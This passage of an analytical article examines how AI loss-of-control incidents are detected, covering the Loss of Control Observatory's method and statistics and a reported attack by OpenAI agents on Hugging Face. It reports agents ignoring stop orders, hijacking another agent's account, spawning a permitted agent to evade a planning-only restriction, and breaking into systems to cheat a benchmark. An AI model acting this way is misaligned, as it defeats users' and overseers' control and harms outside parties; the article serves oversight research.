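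An outsider who finds a suspicious server may not know whom to contact. SentinelLABS could not classify the type of network for 16–19% of hosts and describes nearly a fifth of the infrastructure as anonymous. The share of hosts whose operators can't be identified may be larger, because knowing that a server is on a home broadband network doesn't identify the household.

### The Loss of Control Observatory

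People who use agents sometimes post online about what went wrong. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, collects these posts in its Loss of Control Observatory, with funding from AISI. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes a search of X for posts that mentioned AI together with either signs of scheming or a strong reaction, such as shock. Each post also had to contain an image or a link to a shared chat. A cheap language model removed clearly irrelevant posts, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored the rest from 0 to 9.

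| Stage, 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts collected | 3,391,950 |
| Posts left after the first screening | 183,420 |
| Posts that scored at least 5 | 895 |
| Separate incidents after merging duplicates | 698 |

A score of 5 requires a transcript or screenshot in which misalignment or concealment is a more plausible explanation than an ordinary error. An incident can score 5 even if the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor or the post's credibility is doubtful. The scoring instructions exclude jokes, promotion and deliberate misuse, and the team removed incidents that came from experiments. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so raising the threshold from 5 to 6 would have left 182.

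In several cases, people lost a specific power over an agent. An OpenClaw agent kept deleting or archiving a user's emails after repeated orders to stop. Another agent lost its access to the chat service Discord and took over a different agent's account to continue posting. Google's Gemini, restricted to planning, reportedly started a separate agent that had permission to make changes. These reports show that an order or a revocation can fail in ordinary use, but not how often, because nobody knows how many agents obeyed.

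The scoring is hard to validate at this scale. On 52 test posts, Claude agreed with the consensus of two human experts slightly better than the experts agreed with each other (0.77 against 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement). But if Claude wrongly passed one in 400 of the 183,420 screened posts, those errors would make up about half of the 895 it accepted. To rule out an error rate that high, Claude would have to reject about 1,200 irrelevant test posts without a mistake, by the rule of three.

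Users' choices about what to post bias the data further. X has many programmers and AI enthusiasts, while employees may be unable to share transcripts from work. Users are more likely to report dramatic failures, and they can't report deception they don't notice. The data may well include an agent that ignores a stop order in front of its user, but almost certainly won't include a hidden copy of an agent. Shaffer Shane and colleagues think the true number of cases is almost certainly higher than their count.

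Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold during the study, from 65 to 319, while posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold. Growing interest in the subject therefore doesn't easily explain the whole rise. Growing use of agents might explain it, since several popular agent products appeared in those months. If about five times as many people were using agents by March, the rate per user would not have changed.

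The Observatory later counted 158 incidents in June and 306 in July, according to IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). The News International's headline, *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026), calls this a record, but July's count averages 9.9 incidents a day, slightly below the 10.0 a day between 9 February and 12 March. July may still be the highest calendar month, or the Observatory may have changed its method. News of the attack on Hugging Face in the second half of July may also have prompted more users to post. Comparing the number of screened posts before and after the news, as the team did for the earlier months, would help separate this effect from a real increase.

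Bollinger and colleagues rate user transcripts high on both scales, partly because the Observatory had already shown that the method could work. The argument is reasonable, but the rating is not fully independent because Shaffer Shane advised them throughout their research.

### How the traces fared in July

Bollinger and colleagues wrote on 23 June that nobody had tested their framework on a real incident, "because none have been confirmed". OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face less than three weeks later. The table compares six of the traces with the published accounts of that attack.

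| Trace | What existed | Who could see it during the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked keys | 14 Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset | Anyone who searched the dataset |
| Traffic to model providers | None needed, since the models ran inside OpenAI | OpenAI could see its own models' activity |
| Unexpected connections or replication | Code on 41 Hugging Face workers; an outside storage account | Hugging Face, OpenAI and probably the storage provider |
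| Disproportionate sophistication | An attack on a company in order to cheat on a benchmark | Hugging Face had the attack in its logs; OpenAI had the goal |
| User transcripts | Internal transcripts only, since no customer was involved | OpenAI |
| Incident databases | Nothing to record before the disclosure of 16 July | Nobody |

Only the leaked credentials were public, and they revealed a weakness at Hugging Face, not a problem at OpenAI. The study rates disproportionate sophistication as highly feasible to detect, but here an observer would have needed both companies' records to recognise it. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion from its own security signals. Even if a transcript had appeared on X, the Observatory might have excluded it, because its rules leave out experiments and the agents were being evaluated.

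More was publicly visible in AISI's incident later that month, because the maintainer of the open-source project could read both the malicious change and the fake identities' arguments for it. But the alert still came from AISI's own monitoring. The study had already warned that noticing odd behaviour in public is much easier than attributing it to a particular AI system.

Some cases had already happened when the study appeared. Anthropic's models had broken into outside systems in January and April, and OpenAI's agents had reached the internet by 26 May. *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026) reports that Google announced in September that its Gemini models had hacked three companies' systems in May. The study was right that nobody had publicly confirmed a case, but the companies already had the evidence in their private records.
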